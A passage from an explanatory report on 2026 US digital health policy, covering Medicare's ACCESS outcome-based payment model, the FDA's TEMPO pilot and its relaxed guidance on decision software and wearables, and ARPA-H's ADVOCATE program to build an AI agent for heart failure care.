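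The organization collects the measurements that determine its pay. CMS reduces the risk of misreporting by refusing self-reported blood pressure readings and laboratory values. It accepts self-reported weight, however, and the results for pain, depression and anxiety come from patient questionnaires. Questionnaires are a reasonable way to measure symptoms, but their results are harder to audit than a reading from a connected blood pressure cuff.

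### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a company enrolls 1,000 people with high blood pressure in the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track. None lives in a rural area, and all stay for the full first year. The company can receive at most $360,000, with $288,000 from Medicare and $72,000 from the patients.

CMS pays one-twelfth of Medicare's share, or $24,000, each month until it has paid half. The company receives $144,000 over the first six months and nothing from Medicare for the next six. CMS holds the other $144,000 until it knows the results.

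To earn the full payment, the company needs at least 50% of its patients to meet all their targets. Below 50%, CMS divides the company's success rate by 50% and pays that share of the full amount, though it cannot cut the payment by more than half.

| Patients who meet all targets | Share earned | Medicare's total payment | Paid after the year ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 100% | $288,000 | $144,000 |
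| 400 | 80% | $230,400 | $86,400 |
| 300 | 60% | $172,800 | $28,800 |
| 250 or fewer | 50% | $144,000 | $0 |

The weight target can make a large difference. If 600 patients reach the blood pressure target but 200 of them have obesity and do not lose enough weight, only 400 count. The company loses $57,600, even though 60% of its patients now have much better blood pressure.

Each additional success between 250 and 500 earns the company $576. Outside that range, an additional success doesn't change that year's payment. A company that expects to finish with 550 has no direct financial reason to help the remaining 450 patients, and a company heading for 150 has little reason to try for 200. But CMS also plans to publish each organization's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were, and it can remove an organization that performs badly. It says the 50% threshold will rise with each year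 an organization takes part, but under the current rules the threshold stays the same for everyone through 2027.

CMS can also reduce the payment if patients get the same kind of care elsewhere. For example, a patient with back pain might start physical therapy with another provider while an ACCESS organization is already treating her for it. At least 90% of an organization's patients must avoid such duplicate services. If only 800 of the 1,000 did so, the company would earn 80/90 of the full amount, or $256,000. CMS can cut at most 25% for this reason. It applies only the larger of the two reductions, so a company with 400 successes and 200 patients with duplicate care would still receive $230,400.

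### Are the payments too low?

Organizations considering joining ACCESS re-evaluated the model when CMS published the rates and targets, according to RACmonitor's *More Details on CMS ACCESS Model Emerge as Implementation Looms*. The payment terms help explain why. The first-year payment for high blood pressure works out to $30 a month, or $24 if the company waives the patient's share. This has to cover clinicians, software, the cuff and reporting, and the company receives no money from Medicare in the second half of the year.

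Medicare pays an ACCESS organization only $15 a month for the first year of treating a patient's depression or anxiety, which would not buy much time with a therapist. For a second year of treating depression, it pays at most $72. The patient's own doctor can receive more than that, up to about $100 a year, for reviewing the organization's updates.

CMS set the rates low on purpose. At a launch event in September 2026, Abe Sutton, the Innovation Center's director, said that new technology in health care has often added new costs to old ones. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that the ACCESS rates require organizations to use technology efficiently. A company whose nurses phone every patient each week would probably lose money, while one that automates most contacts and reserves its nurses for patients with problems might do well.

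This makes ACCESS a strong incentive to automate care, even though CMS does not require any particular technology. The effect on patients depends on how well the software recognizes those who need a clinician. Software that does this well gives patients daily attention that no clinic could afford to provide, but if it does this poorly, the low payment rate leaves little money for catching its mistakes.

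The low rates also do not guarantee savings. If a company earns the full payment for a blood pressure patient and her doctor bills the full $100, Medicare spends about $388 on her in the first year. The model reduces spending only if it avoids more than that in other care.

Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems they need, and gives ACCESS as one of four examples. The ACCESS reporting rules support his point. An organization has to send CMS a patient's first measurements within 60 days, new ones roughly every three months and final ones within 60 days of the end of the year, all through a software connection. A patient whose final measurement is missing counts as a failure, even if healthy. Meeting these rules may be fairly easy for digital health companies but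 not for small medical practices.

### Will companies choose easier patients?

Paying for results gives providers a reason to seek patients who are likely to do well. CMS responds that it sets targets relative to each patient's starting point, which reduces the incentive to avoid people far from healthy levels. For example, someone who starts at 180 needs to reach 165, not 129.

This helps, but several kinds of patient are still more attractive to companies than others. A person who starts at 132 needs to drop only three points to finish below 130. In the first two tracks, a company also gets the full first-year rate for a patient referred by another clinician whose measurements are already on target and only need to stay there.

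A patient with high blood pressure, prediabetes, abnormal cholesterol and obesity brings in the same $360 as a patient with high blood pressure alone. The first patient needs more care and has more targets to miss, even though each target starts from her own baseline.

Blood pressure also varies from day to day. People tend to enroll when their readings are high, and some of those readings would have come down anyway, so a company could earn money for improvements it did not cause. CMS has a rule for the clearest cases, people whose pressure is high only in a clinic. Such a patient must leave the model if home readings show that she doesn't have high blood pressure, provided she takes no drugs for it and has no other qualifying condition. The company can keep up to two months of payments if it reports the home readings, but must return all payments if it doesn't.

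Companies have limited power to turn people away. They can ask CMS to approve extra medical exclusions but cannot exclude a whole condition. They can remove a patient only for reasons such as a move or a loss of contact. But they can decide where to advertise, so a company that wants healthier patients could target people who already own a fitness watch.

CMS's own evaluation should be able to separate improvement caused by the model from luck and selection, because CMS randomly assigns about one in ten patients who try to enroll in the first year to a control group. Control patients keep all their normal Medicare benefits but cannot join the track they chose for 12 months. The comparison will probably be better for spending than for blood pressure, because Medicare has claims for everyone, while ACCESS organizations report readings only for the patients they treat. CMS may also change or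 drop the control group in later years.

CMS pays each company according to how its patients change from their own starting point. The evaluation, which compares patients with a control group, does not affect those payments. CMS could therefore pay most of the companies in a track in full and later conclude that the track achieved nothing.

### The patient's own doctor

An ACCESS organization treats only the conditions in its track, so most patients will still need their regular doctor. The organization must ask each patient who that doctor is and, if she agrees, send the doctor an update at three points:

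- within 10 days of starting care, with the treatment plan and first measurements
- within 10 days of passing the patient to another clinician because her needs go beyond what the organization can handle
- within 30 days of the end of the year, with her results and medications

Doctronic's workflow in Utah has no such step, but the ACCESS rule is not very demanding. An organization that changes a patient's blood pressure drug in the third month does not have to tell her doctor until the year is over, although CMS encourages it to do so sooner. If the organization looks for a secure electronic address for the doctor and cannot find one, it has met its obligation.

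The doctor can bill about $30 for reading an update and writing a short note in the patient's record, including any action taken. Medicare pays this once every four months for each track, plus about $10 the first time if the doctor helped the patient get started. The patient pays nothing. The fee gives doctors a reason to read the updates, and perhaps to refer patients, without making them responsible for the results.

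### ACCESS since July 2026

The model started on July 5, 2026, and will run until June 30, 2036. New organizations can apply until April 2033 and can start in January 2027 or at the beginning of any later quarter up to July 2033. Nobody can enroll new patients in the final year.

CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations by April 2026, and most of them had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care. CMS then extended the first group's deadline from April 1 to May 15. By September the number was 160, and Payerchin lists virtual specialty practices, makers of wearable devices and app developers among them. The payment rates clearly did not deter every applicant, but an accepted organization may not treat many patients, and it can withdraw with 180 days' notice.

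In September, CMS announced four more tracks for spring 2027: heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), substance use disorders and quitting tobacco. It will also lengthen the payment period for musculoskeletal pain (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that private insurers covering 165 million people had pledged to adopt similar payments. If they do, a company could spread its costs over many more patients, which would make it easier to operate on Medicare's low rates.

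By November, CMS was sending letters about ACCESS to people on Medicare. Pharmacies had also become interested. In *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), NCPA, the association of independent pharmacists, tells members they could earn $100 for three contacts a year with a patient, through the payment for sharing care with an ACCESS organization.

CMS expanded the model before it could know whether it worked. Patients who enrolled on the first day will not complete their year until July 2027. Organizations can submit final results early for patients who have met their targets, but not before about January 2027 for pain, depression and anxiety, and April 2027 for the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks. They have until early September 2027 to submit everything for the first patients. In December 2026, nobody could yet say what share of patients would meet the targets or how much the companies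 would earn. At the launch event, Sutton described a woman in her 70s whose routine wellness call led her to check her blood pressure, after which a nursing team restarted her medication. Her case illustrates what CMS hopes for, but it is not evidence that the model achieves it.

**AI in ACCESS.** Only a Medicare-enrolled organization with licensed clinicians can join ACCESS, so an AI system cannot join on its own. AI can still do much of the work within a participating organization. CMS describes one type of care in which clinicians use AI as a tool, and another in which software delivers treatment directly under a clinician's supervision. Its examples include AI-guided exercise therapy for joint and muscle pain, overseen by a physical therapist.

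At least one company that puts AI at the center of its service has joined ACCESS. Counsel Health (2026), which calls itself "AI-native", announced in September that it would start treating ACCESS patients in early 2027 at no cost to them, in collaboration with the maker of the Oura ring. It is unclear from the announcement how much its AI will do without a clinician. ACCESS rules do not set a limit, but state licensing law still applies, as do FDA rules if the software is a medical device.

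### What TEMPO lets a company skip

The FDA's rules create a problem for ACCESS. Software that treats high blood pressure or depression is often a medical device, and a company normally needs premarket authorization to sell it for that purpose. The company may need patient data to get authorization, but it cannot simply start treating patients to collect that data.

The usual solution is a clinical study. The FDA's investigational device rules allow a company to test an unauthorized device on people if it meets certain conditions. Two other sets of rules protect participants. Part 50 of Title 21 of the federal regulations covers informed consent, and Part 56 covers institutional review boards, the ethics committees that review research before it begins.

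Under TEMPO, a company can ask the FDA not to enforce any of these requirements while its device is used for ACCESS care. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists premarket authorization, the investigational device rules, and Parts 50 and 56 as examples. A company can also ask for relief from some quality management rules, although the FDA expects participants to have a system that generally complies, to register with the agency, and to list their devices.

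The FDA decides each request separately, so one company may get more relief than another. With this enforcement discretion, a patient can receive an unauthorized device during ordinary care that Medicare pays for, while the company gathers the evidence it would otherwise have gathered in a study.

Relief from the consent and ethics rules is the most sensitive part. ACCESS patients must consent, but to the payment model. Before enrolling, they are told that taking part is voluntary, when they can leave, what they may have to pay, and that they might be placed in the control group. CMS does not require that they be told the FDA has not authorized the device they will use. They would learn this only if the FDA required the company to tell them or the company chose to.

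A reasonable argument against requiring an ethics review is that it takes time and the FDA limits the pilot to devices without the potential for serious risk. An app that records blood pressure and encourages exercise is unlikely to hurt anyone. But risk is harder to judge in some tracks than in others. An app for depression may seem harmless and still miss a patient who is thinking about suicide.

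### How the FDA chooses companies

The FDA accepts companies based in the United States so that it can inspect them and see their records. The device must be close to ready for use, and patients must use it alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. It must also aim to improve results for one of the conditions in the four original ACCESS tracks. When the FDA updated its description of the pilot in July 2026, it did not list heart failure or the other conditions that CMS has since decided to add.

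The agency began taking applications on January 2, 2026. The first step is simple. A company sends an email that identifies its device, proposes a use and lists the requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce. In March, the FDA started asking some of the applicants for more, including:

- evidence that the device is safe enough and works as designed
- grounds for a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit
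- a plan for reducing risks and for collecting and analyzing data from actual use
- targets for patients' results, and the statistical methods for judging them
- a date for applying for normal authorization

The benefit standard is lower than for authorization. A company has to show that its device might help, and can find out during the pilot whether it does. It sends the FDA regular reports on harm to patients, new risks and its progress, which the FDA suggests could come every six months.

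The FDA expects to choose about ten companies for each of the four tracks, or about 40 in all. On July 22, 2026, a little over two weeks after ACCESS began, it named the first, Dexcom, a large maker of glucose sensors (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). Dexcom already knows the FDA's normal process well, so its selection reveals little about how the agency will treat a start-up with a new kind of AI.

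The eligibility rules do not exclude generative AI. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices*, published on the website Yesil Science in September 2026, reported that the government was letting such products reach patients before they were proven safe. However, this secondhand report does not establish that the FDA has selected an AI agent for TEMPO.

### What the data can show, and what happens afterwards

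The FDA expects all companies in TEMPO to eventually apply for normal authorization using the data they have collected, and it agrees on the timing with each company. There is no common end date, and the FDA has not set a deadline for applications to join the pilot.

The data may be less useful than the companies hope, because ACCESS patients receive a package of care that can include an app, a nurse, a new drug and advice on diet. If their blood pressure falls, it will be hard to tell how much the app contributed. The ACCESS control group does not solve this, since it lets CMS compare patients inside and outside a whole track, not patients with and without one device. The FDA could insist on a better comparison when it reviews a company's statistical plan. Real-world data are more informative about problems that appear only in everyday use, such as when older patients cannot work the app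 or stop opening it after a month.

If a company never applies, or the FDA turns it down, the device is still unauthorized and the agency can resume enforcing its rules. ACCESS organizations using the device would then have to stop, because CMS requires them to comply with FDA rules "or otherwise be subject to FDA enforcement discretion". That phrase formally links ACCESS to TEMPO. TEMPO, in turn, covers a device only when an ACCESS organization offers it or receives it for this care. A company can join ACCESS and supply its own device, or supply the device to other organizations in ACCESS. Acceptance into one program does not bring acceptance into the other.

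TEMPO offers little to most companies. It has about 40 places in a field of more than 10,000 organizations. Companies whose products are already authorized for the use in question, or are not legally devices, don't need it. A selected company may not sell the unauthorized device for the same purpose outside ACCESS, which rules out the commercially insured patients who provide most of the industry's income. ACCESS also pays no separate fee for the device, so a company that supplies an app to someone else's blood pressure program has to take its share from the same $360 a year.

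TEMPO makes more sense for a company that has a nearly finished product, intends to seek authorization anyway and would otherwise pay for a study. The company gets patients, some revenue and regular contact with the FDA while it prepares its application. An established company such as Dexcom can afford to accept the low payments and treat the pilot as a cheap way to collect data. A start-up that needs the income to survive is in a weaker position, since Medicare holds back half the money until after the year ends and the start-up would lose access to these patients if its application failed.

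## 6 January 2026: the FDA's new guidance on decision software and wearables

On January 6, 2026, the FDA published two revised guidance documents that relaxed its rules for many more companies than the about 40 that TEMPO can admit. One covers software that advises clinicians, and the other covers low-risk wellness products, including watches and rings that take readings from the body. A company whose product fits the terms can sell it without premarket authorization.

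### What Makary announced

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the documents at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), he said that the FDA's 2022 policy on decision software had "forced" developers to "build dumber software". Under that policy, a program needed FDA review if it gave a doctor one clear answer, but might not if it gave a list of options. Makary predicted that the change would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in investment.

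For wearables, Makary promised "clear lanes" separating consumer-grade from medical-grade products. He later said of consumer-grade products, "we are going to get out of the way", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

Makary also announced that the FDA would deregulate low-risk products, rely more on monitoring products after they go on sale, and write guidance for future AI products. It would cut the number of its guidance documents on software and digital health by about half. It was also working on "a new regulatory framework for AI".

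He gave two examples of where he would draw the line. If an AI tool helps a doctor with colonoscopy images and the doctor finds it useful, the doctor is responsible and the FDA will not stop its use. If an AI system changes a ventilator's settings without a physician, the FDA has to evaluate it thoroughly first. The ventilator example matches existing policy, but the colonoscopy example does not, because under the guidance published that same day, software that analyzes a medical image is still a device.

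The FDA did not ask for public comment before publishing either document. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes this large. FDA rules normally require a comment period for major guidance (Level 1) but not for minor revisions (Level 2). Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) suggests the agency treated the changes as Level 2 even though they look like Level 1, so an opponent might be able to challenge them in court. The firm adds that the procedure could also mean the documents change less than the announcement implied.

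### The four criteria for decision software

The Cures Act's exclusion for clinical decision support (CDS) software is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, the maker must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that collects signals, such as a heart monitor.
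2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

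The first two criteria are about data. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a potassium result in a patient's record counts as medical information, so software may use it, but software that works out the potassium level from a test instrument's electrical response is a device. A single blood pressure reading from an office visit is information, while a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum.

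Under the third criterion, the software must give its recommendation to a professional and must not replace or direct that person's judgment.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests. The software should also flag missing patient information for the doctor.

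The fourth criterion can be hard to meet. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA still considers it a device, because the doctor cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the maker tested it on independent data, or what most influenced the recommendation. Developers of many AI models would have the same difficulty, since even they often cannot explain a particular answer.

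### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The criteria themselves did not change, because only Congress can change them. The FDA changed how it interprets some of them and when it will enforce the law:

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | A device | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce its rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" |
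| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | The FDA removed this statement and now lists some risk scores among the products it will leave alone |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Information about a patient | The kind that clinicians normally discuss | Can include other information if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explaining the software | Detailed disclosure | A summary may be enough, with the most relevant information first |

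**Single recommendations.** The FDA preferred lists of options to a single recommendation because people tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions (automation bias), and a doctor who sees several options has to choose among them. But the law firm Covington (2026) points out that the 2022 policy seemed to require a list even when only one option made clinical sense, which would have forced developers to add options that no good doctor would choose.

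Two lawyers, Danzis and Dworkin (2026), consider the new policy on single recommendations the most consequential change in the document. But the FDA still holds that software with one specific output fails the third criterion, and it offers enforcement discretion rather than an exemption. To qualify, the software must meet every other criterion, so a doctor must still be able to review the reasoning behind the recommendation.

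The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In one of its examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Doctors can often choose between several suitable antibiotics, so the agency may intend to apply the condition loosely, but companies cannot be sure of that.

The new policy also covers some software that drafts documents. A program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a proposed report with a specific diagnosis, as long as it does not analyze the image itself and the radiologist reviews and finalizes the report.

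**Risk prediction.** In 2022 the FDA treated any software that calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device. It now accepts a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program remains a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data whose relevance is not established. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not specify how far ahead a program must predict to avoid review.

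The FDA accepts software that estimates a lung transplant patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after surgery, because doctors use it for planning. It does not accept software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in the hospital and trigger urgent care.

### What the FDA still regulates

Software that analyzes images or sensor signals remains a device even if a doctor reviews every result. This includes programs that look for tumors in scans or detect an irregular rhythm in a heart tracing. Most authorized AI devices are used in radiology and other fields that depend heavily on this data, so the new guidance will not exempt most AI devices from review.

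Software for time-critical decisions also remains a device. The FDA reasons that a doctor in an emergency has no time to check how the software reached its conclusion and is more likely to accept it. The rule also covers software that predicts emergencies, such as a program that uses daily readings from a wearable to predict when a heart failure patient will need hospital care.

This reasoning assumes that doctors with enough time will spend it checking the software. The fourth criterion cannot guarantee that they will, since it concerns only whether the software makes checking possible.

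The exclusion does not cover software for patients or their caregivers, because Congress wrote it for professionals. The FDA states that software that gives patients recommendations meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood sugar and planned exercise.

The FDA can still choose, under other policies, not to enforce its rules for low-risk patient software. According to Covington, earlier drafts of the decision software guidance proposed this for some consumer tools, but the FDA dropped the proposal in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. Covington also says the agency left open how it would treat AI-generated prescription renewals, a question that led to a dispute over Doctronic later in the year.

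### When a wearable counts as a wellness product

To count as a general wellness product, a product must pose a low risk and its maker must intend it only for general wellness. The FDA does not check whether such a product is legally a device, and does not enforce the rules on premarket review, registration, manufacturing quality or injury reports.

The agency kept this definition in January 2026 but greatly expanded what can fit within it. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or similar measures can now qualify if:

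- it does not pierce the skin and is not an implant
- its technology does not create a safety risk that would call for specific regulation, as a laser might
- its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease
- its maker does not intend it to replace an authorized medical device
- it does not prompt or guide specific medical action
- its maker has validated any values that resemble clinical ones

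The product may show numbers, ranges and trends, and relate them to sleep, stress or exercise. It may also tell the user that seeing a health professional could help, as long as it does not name a disease, call the result abnormal or give a clinical threshold.

A claim on the packaging, in an advertisement or in the app can remove a product from this class. The FDA lists references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, treatment advice, alerts that call for medical action, and claims of "medical grade" or clinical accuracy. To keep a product in this class, a maker has to validate its blood pressure readings but may not advertise them as clinically accurate.

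**The WHOOP letter.** The policy reverses a position the FDA took in July 2025, when it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. The FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device whatever WHOOP called it. WHOOP replied that the feature helps users understand how their bodies respond to daily life. The FDA now lists a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure as an example of a wellness product.

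A glucose monitor can count as a wellness product only if it measures through the skin without piercing it, for example with light. The FDA gives the example of a monitor for making food choices that uses tiny needles. The agency excludes it because of the needles, even though its maker warns diabetics not to use it. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* reported more broadly that glucose monitors for making food choices now count as wellness products.

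Ropes & Gray notes that the FDA does not define which values resemble clinical ones or what validation requires. The maker's own tests can be enough, and the maker does not have to show them to the FDA before selling the product. If a watch shows a man a systolic pressure of 118 when the true figure is 150, he could easily take the number as a reason not to see a doctor, even if the watch is labeled as not for diagnosis.

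Because of the ban on thresholds, the watch can correctly display 150 and suggest that he consult a professional, but it cannot indicate that 150 is high. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers. They also find it unclear how a company should set a "wellness" range that differs from the clinical one.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that companies rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion for wellness hardware and for wellness software that refers to a disease. A watch with a blood pressure sensor is hardware, so a later commissioner could reverse the policy without new legislation.

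### Four products under the new rules

One example is a program that reads a patient's chart, including her office blood pressure readings and lab results, and suggests lisinopril to her doctor. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, this program was a device because it recommended one specific treatment. Under the 2026 guidance, its maker can avoid review if the doctor can see the basis for the suggestion and lisinopril is the only clinically appropriate option. The second condition could be hard to meet, since several types of drug are reasonable first choices for many people with high blood pressure. A ranked list is still the safer design for the maker, because the FDA does not consider it a specific directive.

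The FDA considers a hospital program a device, as it did in 2022, if the program scans patients' records and alerts a nurse when someone may be having a stroke. This applies even if the program never analyzes a brain scan. Software that reads a radiologist's report and recommends moving a patient to a major stroke center is also a device. The maker of either product needs premarket authorization.

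How the FDA treats a watch that shows blood pressure now depends mostly on how its maker presents it. If the maker has validated the readings and sells the watch for fitness and recovery, it can be a wellness product. If the app tells users they may have hypertension or should take more of their medicine, the same watch becomes a medical device that the FDA actively regulates. A company that wants doctors to use the watch to treat high blood pressure needs FDA authorization or a place in TEMPO.

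The chatbot is the hardest of the four to classify. Suppose a woman tells it that she takes lisinopril and has developed a cough, and it advises her to stop the drug. If the company intends the chatbot to give such advice, the decision software guidance treats that function as a device because it makes treatment recommendations to patients.

In practice, the FDA may not act against it. On the day of the CES announcement, Makary told Fox News that if a product simply provides information, as ChatGPT or Google does, "we're not going to outrun that lion". Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that he also said the FDA would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. These remarks describe his enforcement priorities and give companies no legal exemption. They also leave open when information given to a patient becomes medical advice.

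### How large was the change?

Law firms disagreed about how much the FDA had changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a "significant shift", and McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach. Ropes & Gray call the two documents together a significant expansion of what the FDA will leave alone. Covington finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift", and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental".

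The firms disagreed largely because they were assessing different things. Covington and Cooley were writing about decision software, while the firms that saw a large change were also considering wearables. Several people interviewed by Fierce Healthcare thought the wellness changes were more important. This seems right, because a blood pressure watch went from the subject of a warning letter to an example of a permitted product. Decision software got a useful exception, but a professional must still be able to review its reasoning.

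Makary's speech went further than either document. He rejected the idea that the FDA should prevent clinicians from "turning their brain off" and relying on a computer, and called for the agency to be "less paternalistic". But the FDA still considers automation bias when it decides whether software meets the fourth criterion, so a company that relied on the speech could end up selling an unauthorized device. Makary also presented the documents as AI policy, although the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI and the decision software guidance mentions it only in passing.

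The Consumer Technology Association, which represents wearable makers and runs CES, welcomed the clearer line between medical and wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had often been too strict with low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry most about risk scores and suggested diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. A doctor may be able to check a risk score's logic but still not know whether its predictions are accurate.

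### The guidance since January

On January 7, the FDA withdrew a third document, its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device. That guidance had adopted international principles for assessing the clinical evidence behind medical software. In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, McCarty (2026) writes that the withdrawal seems to fit the recent relaxation of digital health rules. Companies that need authorization must still provide evidence, but they now have less guidance on what the FDA expects.

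Despite the withdrawal, the decision software guidance still refers readers to the 2017 document for software used by patients. The link leads to a copy kept by an international group of regulators.

The FDA reissued the decision software guidance on January 29 with what it called a minor correction, removing a reference to time-critical decisions that did not match the January 6 changes. Time-critical software is still regulated. The FDA holds that it fails the fourth criterion, and several examples in the guidance still list it as also failing the third. In September 2026 the FDA's website still listed the January version as current.

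The agency also planned to revise its policy on mobile medical apps in fiscal year 2026. The revision could clarify the regulatory status of symptom checkers and other software for patients, which the January guidance left largely unresolved.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. This is the closest the agency has come to the AI framework Makary promised, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions for the public, including some about AI agents, and does not change what companies may sell.

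The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A program that summarizes a guideline for a doctor would rank low on both, while software that changes a ventilator's settings, Makary's example, would rank high. The agency also suggests that software for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able to recognize an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

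Another proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. TEMPO already does this on a small scale. This approach could bring useful products to patients sooner, and some failures of generative AI may appear only in everyday use. But the first patients could be exposed to problems that a longer review would have found, so the approach depends on companies detecting and reporting harm quickly.

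The FDA also asked about a "competency-based" way to evaluate these devices. Some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, so the more a product resembles a doctor, the harder it is to decide which regulator should evaluate it.

The comment period closed on October 19. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but asks the agency to refine them and clarify that they apply only to software that is legally a device.

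Makary left the FDA before the framework was finished. He resigned on May 12, 2026, and the agency has had no permanent commissioner since, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner when the discussion paper appeared. In November the White House withdrew its nomination of Heidi Overton for the permanent post after support among Senate Republicans wavered.

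On November 30, Health Secretary Kennedy named his ally Sara Brenner, a physician, the next acting commissioner. She previously worked in the FDA's device center, which issued the January documents and the discussion paper. Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, sees little chance that the Senate will confirm a permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends. Kennedy publicly praised the new wearables policy in January, so Brenner seems unlikely to reverse it. Her views on generative AI are less clear, and she will have to decide whether to turn the discussion paper into guidance.

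## 13 January 2026: ARPA-H's ADVOCATE program for an AI cardiology agent

ARPA-H announced its ADVOCATE program on January 13 (American Hospital Association, 2026), a week after the FDA published its new guidance. The program, whose name stands for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation, seeks teams to build an AI system that treats patients and changes their prescriptions. Such a system remains fully regulated under the guidance. ARPA-H defines agentic AI as systems that can act independently toward a set goal with minimal human oversight, and it wants to produce the first one with FDA authorization to provide specialist care directly to patients.

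### Why ARPA-H chose heart failure

ARPA-H's main argument is that there are too few specialists. More than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease. Nearly half of US counties (1,454 of 3,143) have no practicing cardiologist, according to Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. The share of patients affected is probably smaller, since many of these counties have few residents.

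The undertreatment of heart failure is a stronger argument for the program. About 7.7 million Americans have heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs and fluid can collect in the lungs and legs. The standard treatment is four classes of drugs, which doctors introduce and increase over several months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium at each step. This takes many contacts with each patient and often does not happen. *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy* (DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of US patients with the most studied form of heart failure receive the recommended drugs. Hodson cites registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients took target doses of at least three of the four classes. With so few patients fully treated, many of those who are undertreated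 must already have a cardiologist.

Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, also had a regulatory reason. Low-risk health software often falls into a gray area, and Warraich, who used to work at the FDA, wanted a product clearly within the FDA's authority so that ARPA-H and the FDA could set a precedent. "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor," he said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, but it can authorize a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure.

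### The two agents and the health systems

The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), divides the work into three technical areas.

**The patient-facing agent.** A primary care doctor or cardiologist "prescribes" the agent to a patient, who can then reach it at any hour by app, website, phone or text. The agent reads her electronic health record and data from devices that measure, for example, her weight, blood pressure and heart rate. The health care organization that controls the agent decides what it may do. Its tasks can include:

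- answering questions and suggesting diagnoses and treatments
- managing prescription orders and changing existing prescriptions for heart failure, high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat)
- changing appointments and giving advice on diet and exercise
- recognizing urgent cases and passing them to the right member of the clinical team

Warraich describes the scope as what a cardiologist could do over the phone. This goes well beyond Doctronic's system in Utah, which can only renew existing prescriptions and does not see laboratory results. Teams must build on an existing AI model because ARPA-H will not fund training one from scratch.

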